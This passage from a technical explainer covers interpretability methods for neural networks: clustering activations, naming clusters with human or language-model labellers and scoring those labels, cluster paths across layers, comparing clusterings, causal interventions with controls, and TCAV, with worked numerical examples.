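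A high match rate can also result from shared spelling. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compared the clusters of seven models with a long list of categories covering spelling, grammar and meaning. The overall match ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for the multilingual model XLM-R, but as many as 48% of a model's clusters matched because their members shared a sequence of letters. Sajjad and colleagues think such clusters are so common in multilingual models because these models cut words into many small pieces.

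This method is convenient for program code because a parser can determine the grammatical role of every token. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort the last-layer activations of three code models into 350 clusters each. Their method, CoCoA, counts the clusters that match a grammatical tag and the tags that have at least one matching cluster.

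| Model | Clusters that match a tag | Tags with a matching cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 of 350 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 of 350 | 28% |
| UniXcoder | 96 of 350 | 7% |

These figures use a threshold of 90%. Raising it to 95% makes little difference, leaving 314, 250 and 88 matching clusters. CodeBERT's 328 matching clusters share only 36 tags (second column), or about nine clusters per tag, so a reader can't distinguish those nine by the tag alone. One cluster contains "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow", which a parser treats as ordinary names but a programmer would call mathematical operations.

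A longer list of categories would help. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Atlas, an automated system that labelled a training corpus with more than 33,000 concepts from fields such as medicine and law. A study with people checked whether the concepts were meaningful and not just fluent phrases from a language model.

### Asking a language model for a label

A language model can propose names that are not on any list. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label. Human raters found 90.7% of the labels acceptable, but considered about a quarter of those imprecise.

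Tokens are often ambiguous without context. Sharma and colleagues initially gave GPT-4o only the tokens in each cluster, and it labelled "<" an "Opening Bracket" where the symbol restricted a data type. They later added the lines of code containing the tokens, two worked examples and instructions for confusing cases to the prompt. In it, they asked for a label, three to five tags and a short description. They then reduced the 1,724 labels to a standard set of 43, which makes clusters easier to compare but discards some detail.

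Another improvement is to include texts from outside the cluster. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the basic approach for SAE features, in which a language model is given some texts with high activations and some with low ones and asked which concept only the first group shares. For clusters, the contrasting texts can come from neighbouring clusters.

Newer systems make labelling iterative. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an AI agent propose an explanation for an SAE feature, test it and revise it. The agent's instructions also require its hypothesis to align with the topics under study. This keeps the search focused but may lead the agent to find what the researcher expected.

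### Picturing an average activation

An older method for image networks uses pictures instead of words. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) made a map of pictures that represent average activations in the InceptionV1 network.

1. Run a million photographs through the network and save the activation of one random patch from each.
2. Use UMAP to arrange the activations in two dimensions, with similar ones close together.
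3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. For each average, start with an arbitrary image and adjust it step by step until it produces a similar activation.
5. Label the cell with the class that the average activation most supports, such as "fireboat".

The resulting atlas has regions of animal heads, fur, water, fruit and printed text. Its cells are squares on a map rather than clusters. Carter and colleagues also tried k-means and other clustering algorithms, but found the pictures of the centroids harder to interpret. They give no measurements for this comparison.

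One of the atlas's pictures associated with great white sharks resembled a baseball, apparently because red stitching looks like a shark's teeth and gums. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs per class, and the patches caused the intended mistake about two times in five. This is better evidence for the interpretation than a plausible picture, because the researchers used the interpretation to predict a mistake that they then observed.

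The pictures still need interpretation, and the method that generates them can mislead. In the same network, for example, the pictures generated for Cammarata's V-shape neuron were full of fur and whiskers. Averaging over a cell that is too large can also combine different features into a picture that represents none of them well.

### Testing a name

A name should let someone who has never seen the cluster recognise its members. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) tests labels for SAE features this way, and the same test works for clusters. A judge, usually a language model, receives the label and a mix of members and non-members, and decides which ones the label fits. These examples should be ones the labeller has not seen.

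Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 of the 400,000 tokens in a sample. The 20 members nearest the centroid are all months, so the labeller calls the cluster "months". The judge then receives 100 random members and 100 random non-members, and selects 55 members and no non-members. The other 45 members are weekdays, years and holidays.

Precision is the share of the selected tokens that are members, here 55/55 = 1. Recall is the share of the members that the judge selected, here 55/100 = 0.55. The F1 score combines the two:

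F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

A random sample of 20 members would almost certainly have shown the labeller that the label didn't fit the whole cluster. When a label fits only 55% of a cluster, the chance that it fits all 20 members of a random sample is 0.55²⁰, or about 1 in 156,000. The labeller missed the other 45% because its 20 members were the ones nearest the centroid.

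The labeller tries again with "dates and times". The judge now selects 98 members and 2 non-members, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.98. But members make up half of the tokens in the test and only 1 in 400 of those in the sample. If the new label fits 2% of all non-members, it fits about 8,000 tokens outside the cluster. If "months" fits only 1 in 1,000 non-members, it fits about 400 of them.

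| Label | F1 on the balanced test | Precision on all tokens | F1 on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Dates and times | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The label that scores better on the balanced test scores worse on the whole sample, because most of the tokens it fits belong to other clusters. Neither label is a good name. The judge must be given non-members that are hard to reject, such as "yesterday" or "noon", because these show what the right name must exclude. The problem is greater for SAE features, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that each is active in less than 0.01% of contexts.

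A judge can test a feature's label in two ways. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are correct. Running both is useful because a label that identifies the right tokens but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

A feature with a low score can still represent a concept. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. A labeller who also sees what the model writes next may find a name they would miss by looking only at the inputs, as with the neuron that promotes the word "John".

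### How naming goes wrong

A label can be too narrow or too broad depending on which examples the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were often concise and specific but missed much of what activated the feature, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes led to labels too broad to be meaningful. A labeller who has to account for every member of a cluster, including a few that the algorithm misplaced, may end up with a label like "common English words". Labels can also change with the corpus, even when the network stays the same.

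Labellers may also be reluctant to admit that they see no pattern. Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable, and it named 21 of them. It may have recognised names or terms that the annotators didn't know, but a language model can also find something in common among almost any set of words. Testing it on groups of randomly chosen words would help to distinguish these explanations. If it named most of those too, then its naming a cluster would be no evidence of a pattern, and we could rely only on the judge's score.

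In their final prompt, Sharma and colleagues ask what role the tokens play and offer no way to answer "none", although their standard tags include "Unclear Behavioral Role", which applied to 21 clusters. Dalvi and colleagues let their annotators answer "no" or "can't judge" from the beginning, which makes their 87% more credible than it would be if every cluster had needed a name.

### How well labellers agree

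Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. The annotators of the BERT clusters agreed with the final decision on whether a cluster was meaningful 91.7% of the time. But 87.1% of the clusters were meaningful, so two people giving random answers in those proportions would agree on 0.871² + 0.129² = 77.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

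This gives (0.917 − 0.775) / 0.225 = 0.63, close to the 0.61 that Dalvi and colleagues report from a slightly different calculation and describe as substantial agreement. However, their figure measures each annotator's agreement with the final decision, which depended on the annotators' answers, so agreement between annotators was probably lower.

People agree less when the question is more demanding. Mousi and colleagues report a kappa of only about 0.3 for whether an acceptable ChatGPT label was also precise. Sharma and colleagues asked three researchers whether a cluster helped to explain why a model had identified a piece of code as, say, Java or PHP. The researchers said yes in 48.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.53. All of these figures come from people judging a cluster or label they were shown. Two people who name a cluster independently could agree much less.

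Comparisons between human and machine labels are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable with the improved prompt. Its semantic tags were better than the human ones for 83.2% of clusters, and its syntactic labels were better for 38.4%. All three percentages come from one expert, whose questionnaire identified which labels were GPT-4o's. The human labels came from undergraduates with Java experience, so the results show that a language model can outperform those students in one expert's opinion, but they do not establish that its labels are correct.

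## Comparing clusters across layers, inputs and training stages

A named cluster describes an input at only one layer. To follow an input from photograph to label, a researcher has to link the clusters at successive layers. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) proposed clustering each layer separately, then listing the clusters that an input falls into, in layer order. They call this list a decision path.

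One study clustered the activations of a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 30 clusters at the second hidden layer and 15 at the third. Four paths through these clusters accounted for 97.3% of the zeros. Each path went through a different cluster at the second layer, corresponding to a different writing style, and all four led to the same cluster at the third. A few unusual zeros went through a cluster that consisted mostly of sixes.

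The same method can follow a network as it reads a sequence. İrsoy and Alpaydın also trained a recurrent network on the pen movements of handwritten digits. Early in the sequence, many 2s, 3s and 7s shared a cluster because all three have a rounded stroke at the top right. The 7s moved to another cluster once the stroke had gone far enough down, and the 3s separated from the 2s after that.

### Cluster paths and how to measure them

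Kroeger and Bindschaedler developed this idea into cluster paths.

1. Run the training inputs through the network and save the activations at L chosen layers.
2. Run k-means separately at each layer l, with K_l clusters, and keep the centroids.
3. For a new input, find the nearest centroid at each layer.
4. Write down the cluster numbers in order. An input nearest to centroid 2 at the first chosen layer, 5 at the second and 1 at the third has the path 2→5→1.

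They evaluate the paths with four measures:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Path complexity | Ω = K_1 × K_2 × … × K_L | Number of possible paths |
| Weighted-path purity | (1/n) Σ_γ max_j n_γj | Share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path |
| Decision-alignment faithfulness | (1/n) Σ_x [g(γ(x)) = f(x)] | Share of inputs for which a surrogate model reproduces the network's prediction from the path alone |
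| Path agreement | (1/n) Σ_x (1 − d(x, x′)/L) | Average share of layers at which an input and an altered copy fall into the same cluster |

Here n is the number of inputs and n_γj is the number of inputs of class j on path γ. The surrogate g is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and f is the network. The square bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of layers at which the two paths differ. For example, the paths 2→5→1 and 2→5→3 have an agreement of 2/3. If one path has five cats and one dog and another has four dogs, the weighted purity is (5 + 4)/10 = 0.9.

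### A network trained to use the wrong cue

To test whether paths can expose a shortcut, Kroeger and Bindschaedler added a small coloured square to photographs of cats and dogs. In 90% of the photographs, the square was red for cats and blue for dogs. In the rest, its colour was random. A small network trained on these photographs learned to classify the squares instead of the animals. It was 96.5% accurate on similar photographs, but only 54% accurate when all the colours were random.

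The four clustered layers had 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths through them. Three of these paths contained 9,997 of the 10,000 photographs.

| Path | Photographs | Animals | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 cats, 4,526 dogs | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 cats, 41 dogs | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 cats, 431 dogs | Many colours |

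Only two photographs on the first path lacked a blue square, so at least 50 of the 52 cats on that path had one. These cats followed the same path as the dogs. If the clusters had depended on the animals' faces, these cats should have been grouped with the other cats.

The purity scores are weaker evidence. Weighted purity was 0.96 on the normal test photographs and 0.54 on those with random colours, almost exactly the network's accuracy in each case. This is expected because the last of the four "layers" is the network's output scores. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes how a classifier has mapped images of the same class close together by its final layer, so purity there mostly measures how often the network's answer is right. In the table, the second and third paths differ only in the output scores.

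Kroeger and Bindschaedler also knew about the squares in advance, so they could count the colours on each path. Someone who didn't know would have to notice the pattern in the pictures, which is easy with a bright red square but much harder with a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, also revealed the red and blue squares and need only one photograph at a time. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can use paths to confirm a suspected shortcut. To test whether paths can also help people find an unsuspected one, the researchers would have to show them to people who didn't know about the squares.

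### How much of the output a path predicts

The next network classified celebrity photographs as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used five clusters for each of three hidden layers and for the output scores, and measured how often the surrogate matched the network.

| Clusters given to the surrogate | Match with the network |
|---|---|
| Output scores only (5 clusters) | 71% |
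| Hidden layers only | 78% |
| Hidden layers and output scores (5 clusters) | 81% |
| The same, with 10 clusters for the output scores | 88% |
| The same, with 15 clusters for the output scores | About 90% |

The rise from 81% to 90% comes entirely from dividing the output scores more finely, so it doesn't indicate a better explanation. The highest of the five scores always gives the network's answer. k-means groups the scores by distance and ignores which is highest, so it loses some information about the answer, and extra clusters recover part of it. The 78% is more informative because it measures how well the clusters predict the answer before the network has produced it.

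Even that figure may be too high, because Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested the surrogate on photographs that were new to it but had been used to train the network and form the clusters. An earlier surrogate, from Liu and Arık's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (2020), matched its network on 100% of the network's training images but on 92.3% of new ones.

They clustered four layers of a network for classifying small photographs, with 15 clusters per layer. An image can belong partly to several clusters, and each layer makes its own prediction:

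p(class | image) = Σ_k p(class | cluster k) × p(cluster k | image)

If, at one layer, an image belongs 80% to a cluster where 90% of the training images are horses and 20% to a cluster where 10% are, that layer gives "horse" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The surrogate then averages the layers' predictions. This avoids counting paths, but the surrogate can't learn that two clusters at different layers have a special meaning in combination.

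The match fell to 61% on a harder task with 20 broad categories, where the network was only 59% accurate. Someone using those clusters to explain the network would therefore explain roughly two in five predictions incorrectly.

Combining layers helps to find similar images. At the first of the four layers, Liu and Arık found clusters based on colour and simple shapes, including one that grouped a cat with a frog. At the last layer, a cluster might contain only horses' bodies facing the same way. In 316 trials, people chose which of 12 training images looked most like a test image. They picked an image suggested by the four layers together 130 times, and one suggested by the network's final features 56 times.

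Paths can also suggest why a network makes particular mistakes. In the hair network, two paths for blond hair differed only at the first clustered layer. The photographs on one path had warm, earth-coloured backgrounds and included several people with brown hair who were misclassified as blond. Those on the other had stark black or white backgrounds, and none of the photographs shown were misclassified. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the background and the person's gender probably outweighed the hair. This is plausible, but they inferred it from looking at the photographs. Changing only the background of a photograph would test the background's effect directly.

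They also altered photographs slightly to see whether the paths would change before the predictions did. After rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to 5% and resizing of up to 10%, path agreement was 77%, while about 90% of predictions stayed the same. They take this as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable. However, an activation near the boundary between two clusters can cross it after a tiny movement, and more clusters mean more boundaries. Increasing K can therefore make path agreement almost arbitrarily low without any change in the network.

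### The number of paths

The number of possible paths grows quickly because each layer multiplies it by that layer's number of clusters. In a vision transformer with 12 blocks and an output layer, 20 clusters at each would allow 20¹³ paths, or about 80 million billion. Kroeger and Bindschaedler instead clustered only three of the blocks, into 20 clusters each, and the output scores, into 100. That leaves 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000 possible paths.

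Their 150,000 photographs used 28,712 of the possible paths, or 3.6%. They take this as a sign that the network concentrates on a small fraction of them, but 150,000 photographs could have used at most 19% of the paths even if each had taken a different one. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the photographs. The remaining 53%, about 79,500 photographs, were spread over 27,712 paths, or roughly three per path, which is too few to name a path with any confidence. The hair network was much easier to summarise because it used only 131 of 625 possible paths, and 40 of them covered 93% of the photographs.

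One way to avoid this problem is to name the 160 clusters instead of the paths. Kroeger and Bindschaedler gave a language model photographs from paths that differed at only one layer and asked it what distinguished them. At the fifth block, for example, it named one cluster "Clear-sky backdrop" and another "Cloudy backgrounds". These names came from comparing paths that shared all their other clusters, so they may not fit the same two clusters on other paths.

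Another option is to record only the steps from a cluster in one layer to a cluster in the next. The transformer has 800,000 possible paths but only 20 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 × 100 = 2,800 possible steps. Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, estimate how likely each step is and draw the steps as a graph. For large image networks, they cluster the activations at each location in a picture, so one cluster might represent a monkey's eye and a cluster in a later layer might represent its whole face.

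Their full graph can still have thousands of clusters, so they keep only those that best explain a later cluster. The score of an earlier cluster t for a later cluster s is

(number of times t occurs beneath s) × log [p(t beneath s) / p(t)]

where "beneath" means in the part of the earlier layer that feeds into s. Suppose "fur" makes up 40% of the locations beneath "monkey face" but 10% of locations overall. Each occurrence then adds log 4, or about 1.39. "Sky", at 30% in both, adds nothing however often it occurs. The graph is much smaller than a list of paths, but it has a cost: if fur leads to "face" only when an eye came before it at a still earlier layer, the separate steps won't show this.

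### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If most familiar inputs follow common paths, a rare path may mean that an input is unlike the training data. Kroeger and Bindschaedler built a detector on this idea, using a different kind of cluster. The detector reduces each layer's activation to six numbers (maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length) and clusters these with a Gaussian mixture. If an input's six numbers are very unlikely for its cluster, the detector replaces the cluster number with −1. It then flags the input if few or no training inputs had the same path.

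They tested this on networks for faces, house numbers, and animals and vehicles, using seven collections of unfamiliar images for each. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 6% to 7% of unfamiliar ones. The best of three existing methods wrongly accepted 25% for the face network, 21% for the house-number network, and 65% for the animal and vehicle network.

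These are large improvements, but one of the seven collections came from the same set of random images the researchers used to choose the number of clusters, and two others were pure noise. The results also provide little evidence about the paths in the earlier experiments. Six summary numbers can show that an activation is unusually large without indicating what the image contains, so the detector can work well even if nobody can name its clusters. Testing a detector that used the six numbers without paths would show how much the paths contribute.

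### Comparing two clusterings

Cluster paths follow inputs through one network. Comparing two networks, or the same network before and after further training, is harder because cluster numbers are arbitrary. Cluster 7 in one model may correspond to cluster 212 in another, or to nothing. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* addressed this by aligning a fine-tuned language model's clusters with those of the original model. In a model fine-tuned to detect hate speech, one cluster consisted of racial slurs. Matching clusters one to one is awkward when one cluster has split into three.

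Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, avoid matching by comparing pairs of inputs. If two inputs share a cluster in one model, do they also share one in the other? Their score, concept-based alignment (CBA), also allows an input to belong partly to several clusters. In the version that Specht and colleagues use for language models, the similarity of items i and j in clustering P is

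s_P(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|

where P_ic is the degree to which item i belongs to cluster c. The alignment of clusterings P and Q is

CBA(P, Q) = 1 − the average of |s_P(i, j) − s_Q(i, j)| over all pairs

Take four items, A, B, C and D. The first clustering has the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. The second has {A, B, C} and {D}. The third has A and B in one group, D in the other, and C half in each.

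| Pair | First clustering | Second clustering | Third clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CBA with the first clustering | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When every item belongs to exactly one cluster, as in this example, CBA is the Rand index, the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree. The first two clusterings agree on three of the six pairs, so their CBA is 0.5.

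A score of 0.50 sounds like partial agreement, but any split of these four items into three and one would score 0.50 against the first clustering. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the score expected by chance:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (1 − expected score)

*Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) points out that the index, when not corrected for chance, approaches its upper limit as the number of clusters increases. Two random clusterings with ten equal clusters agree on about 82% of pairs, and two with 100 equal clusters agree on about 98%, because both put most pairs in different clusters. CBA does not correct for this, so its scores are more useful for comparison with one another than as percentages of shared concepts.

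### Nine language models

Specht and colleagues applied this score to nine language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Their method, non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery (NLMCD), groups tokens with HDBSCAN, which can leave some tokens unclustered. The median share of tokens in a cluster was 0.447. The share fell from about 0.65 in early layers to 0.4 in later ones, so an explanation based on these clusters omits most of the tokens in the later layers.

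The unassigned tokens also affect the alignment score, because the formula gives two tokens that belong to no cluster a similarity of 1, as if they shared one. If two unrelated clusterings each assigned a random 44.7% of tokens to hundreds of small clusters and left the rest unassigned, their CBA would be about 0.63. Real memberships are graded, so this isn't the true chance level for these models, but the researchers' colour scale for these scores only runs from 0.60 to 0.85. Shuffling the tokens in one clustering and recomputing the score would give a proper baseline.

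Another experiment, which did use shuffling, measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same clusters. In Qwen3-32B, the overlap was 0.286 for translations and 0.247 for randomly paired sentences, so most of it did not depend on shared meaning. The difference was 0.039 in this model, 0.024 in Llama and only 0.001 in GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English.

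Comparing every layer of a model with every other layer gives a grid of scores. In the larger models, the grids have two blocks, one in the middle layers and one near the output. The layers within a block group tokens in much the same way, while the layers outside the blocks change more gradually. A researcher with limited storage might therefore record one layer from each block. However, some of the pattern may come from changes in which tokens HDBSCAN leaves out of its clusters.

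The score passed a basic check, as the most similar other layer was a direct neighbour for 99.7% of layers. A standard similarity measure that doesn't use clusters reached 97.8%, and another reached 100%, so this check hardly distinguishes between them. CBA's advantages are that neighbouring layers stand out more clearly from the rest, and that a researcher can trace a high or low score to particular clusters.

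Qwen models of different sizes had similar clusters at similar relative depths. Llama and Qwen models of about the same size were much less alike and showed this pattern only weakly, so names for the clusters in one family may be of little use in another. Vielhaben and colleagues found that four image transformers with the same architecture but different training had more similar clusters in the first half of the network than in the second, where each model specialises in its own task.

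### What changes during training

Developers usually train a language model first on large amounts of text and then in further stages. The Tulu-3 models, which start from Llama-3.1-8B, are useful for comparing these further stages because their developers published a version from each one. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

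Specht and colleagues found the largest shift between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The last two stages were the most alike, with scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 at most layers. The researchers cite separate evidence from the models' weights that fits this pattern. Supervised fine-tuning changed weights throughout the model, while DPO left about 81% of them unchanged.

All the scores stayed above 0.8, which they interpret as a sign that most concepts form before fine-tuning. It is hard to interpret the scores this precisely without a chance level or a measure of how much the method's results vary between runs on the same model. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran their clustering twice on each image model with different starting points, the two results agreed only to about 0.84 in the late layers of most models. If the same is true for language models, a score of 0.85 could occur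 even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

Alignment between most versions dropped from layer 14 to layer 15 and stayed low until about layer 22. Specht and colleagues suggest that layer 14 is particularly important for the behaviour that fine-tuning changes. The drop was largest in comparisons with the base model, which supports the view that training caused it. But it also occurred between later versions, so clusters at that depth may instead be less stable. Clustering layer 15 of a single model several times would help separate the two explanations.

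They then matched clusters from before DPO with clusters from after it. At layer 14, the best matches made sense, such as month names with month names. At layer 15, one of the best matches paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". They take such mismatches as evidence that the concepts changed, but the matching method could also produce them. It averages the differences between two clusters over all pairs of tokens, and most pairs include no member of a small cluster. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, two clusters of 50 tokens each would have an average difference of about 0.001 even if they shared no tokens, and the method accepts any match with an average below 0.0025.

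## Testing whether a cluster affects the output

In the small network for house numbers, the clusters separated light digits from dark ones, but this difference did not affect the output. A simpler example is a layer of two neurons with the activation (3, 4), followed by a layer that outputs twice the second number. The output is 8 whether the first number is 3 or 300, so clusters based on the first number would not affect it.

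*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the same problem with probes, which can decode a property that later layers may never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a model's true-or-false answers. It split the activations just before the answer into SAE features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in them would shift the answer. The results suggest that many features a probe relies on do not drive the answer.

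*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction causally inert if it has almost no effect on the output. It also defines an error for interventions, which are deliberate changes to an activation during a run:

L_int = average of ‖ỹ − g(f + δ)‖²

Here f is the value of some property, δ is the amount the researcher adds to it, g(f + δ) is the output the new value should produce, and ỹ is the output the network produces. In the two-neuron layer, let f be the second number, so the correct output is 2f. Raising f from 4 to 5 should change the output from 8 to 10. Changing the second number does produce 10, for an error of 0. If the researcher instead changes the first number because it usually rises and falls with the second, the output stays at 8, for an error of 4.

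### Three ways to change an activation

One kind of intervention removes a direction v from an activation h by projection:

h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), h·v is 3 and v·v is 1, so removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 4). If the next layer adds the two numbers, its output falls from 7 to 4. If the next layer doubles the second number, its output stays at 8. Dividing by v·v makes the length of v irrelevant, so v = (5, 0) also gives (0, 4). Subtracting (5, 0) directly would give (−2, 4), which reverses the sign of the component along v.

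Another intervention moves an activation x toward a cluster's centroid μ. Shafran and colleagues used this formula in their steering experiments:

x′ = (1 − a)x + aμ

With x = (3, 4), μ = (7, 0) and a = 0.25, the result is (4, 3). At a = 1, the centroid completely replaces the activation, so everything specific to that input is lost. Shafran and colleagues tried 15 strengths for each centroid, generated eight texts at each strength, and reported the best-scoring set. Their results show that centroids can steer a model at some strength, but a user would still have to find that strength. In most settings, centroids steered better than a difference of means, which is the average activation for texts about a concept minus the average for neutral texts.

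Researchers can also swap part of one input's activation for the corresponding part of another's:

h′ = h_A + ((h_B − h_A)·v / v·v) v

With h_A = (3, 4), h_B = (7, 1) and v = (1, 0), the result is (7, 4). In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe such a test from the benchmark RAVEL. A model completes a sentence about which country Paris is in, while the researcher swaps in the relevant part of its activation for Tokyo. The answer should change from France to Japan, but the model should still give the right language for Paris. Without this requirement, swapping the whole activation would pass the test without isolating anything. (The localisation tests in which MFA beat SAEs on every task were swaps of this kind.)

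### Choosing a fair control

Almost any large change to an activation will affect the output, so an intervention needs a control, usually a random direction of equal size. This control is weak in a layer with thousands of dimensions, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the activation and projecting it out changes very little. Projecting out a centroid can remove most of the activation, because a centroid includes whatever all activations have in common.

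Suppose two clusters have centroids (10, 1) and (10, −1). For an activation at (10, 1), projecting out its own centroid leaves (0, 0). Projecting out the other centroid leaves about (0.2, 2.0), so it removes nearly as much of the activation. A researcher who used only a random direction as a control would attribute the effect to the cluster, when it comes mostly from the first coordinate, which both centroids share. Subtracting the average of all activations, (10, 0), from the activation's own centroid gives v = (0, 1). Projecting out v removes only the difference between the clusters and leaves (10, 0).

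An unrelated cluster is therefore a better control than a random direction. For steering, the researcher can move the activation the same distance toward the centroid of an unrelated cluster. For a swap, the researcher can use a second input that shares the property, and the answer should not change.

Hoang and colleagues used a similar control for SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They found features that were active in nearly all of the model's correct answers to a task and removed them together. They then compared the result with removing each of 20 control sets of the same size, whose features had similar strength and were active about equally often. In a task that required finding the label the prompt assigned to a group of words, removing nine features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while the control sets left it at 93.6% on average. In another task, which required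 copying a word from earlier in the prompt, removing five features from a different type of SAE reduced accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. This difference is small enough that slightly more damaging controls would remove most of the evidence that the five features matter.

Any method that rebuilds activations can introduce a confound. Rebuilding an activation from an SAE with one feature missing removes the feature but also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. When Hoang and colleagues removed sets of features, they added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the missing features were the only difference. Replacing an activation with its cluster's centroid has the same problem on a larger scale, since it discards every difference between the members of the cluster.

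If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the property. It may store the property along several directions, so removing one leaves the others intact. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models in which a probe could read spatial information. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, not distinguishable from zero, and removing 16 directions did not produce a selective effect either. The paper concludes that the information is entangled with the model's general capacity, so it may be impossible to remove the information without damaging that capacity.

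### Activations the network never produces

An altered activation may also be unlike anything the network produces on its own. For example, if a model arranges the months in a ring, January might be at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). Moving January halfway toward July gives (0, 0), in the empty centre of the ring. The later layers will still compute an output from this point, but that output is little evidence of how they process real months.

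*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a problem with moving activations in a straight line from one group toward another. In a language model that predicts numbers, one group of activations led to predictions spread around 300, and another led to predictions spread equally widely around 700. Moving the first group toward the average of the second should have given predictions around 500 with the same spread. The predictions did average 500, but they were much more widely spread, because the activations lie along a curve and the straight line leaves it.

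In their work on the cross-layer codebook method, Garg and colleagues projected a codebook direction out of the activation for each film review, then had a probe classify the review as positive or negative. With RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell to 6%. Erasing the sentiment should have left accuracy at about 50%, but the projection moved nearly all the activations to the wrong side of the probe's boundary. The probe therefore relies on this direction, but a larger fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the concept was removed more cleanly.

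A simple precaution is to measure how far the altered activation is from the nearest recorded one. If that distance is much larger than the usual distance between neighbouring recorded activations, the network is working outside its normal range. Trying changes of several sizes also helps, because an effect that appears only after a very large change is weak evidence about how the network handles ordinary inputs.

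### Concepts and segments in image networks

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) avoids making large changes to the activations by estimating how an extremely small one would affect the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for concepts that people choose.

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
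2. Record their activations at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
3. Take the direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the concept.
4. For each image of a class, such as zebras, calculate how the score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved slightly along v.
5. Count the share of zebra images for which the score would rise.

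The fourth step uses the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) lists how fast the class score rises with each number in the activation. If ∇h(x) is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the image counts in favour of stripes. If this happens for 80 of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of the effect, so an image with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 10.

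A random collection of images also produces a direction with a score, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images in the comparison set. They kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. At one layer, this test eliminated "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps and were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

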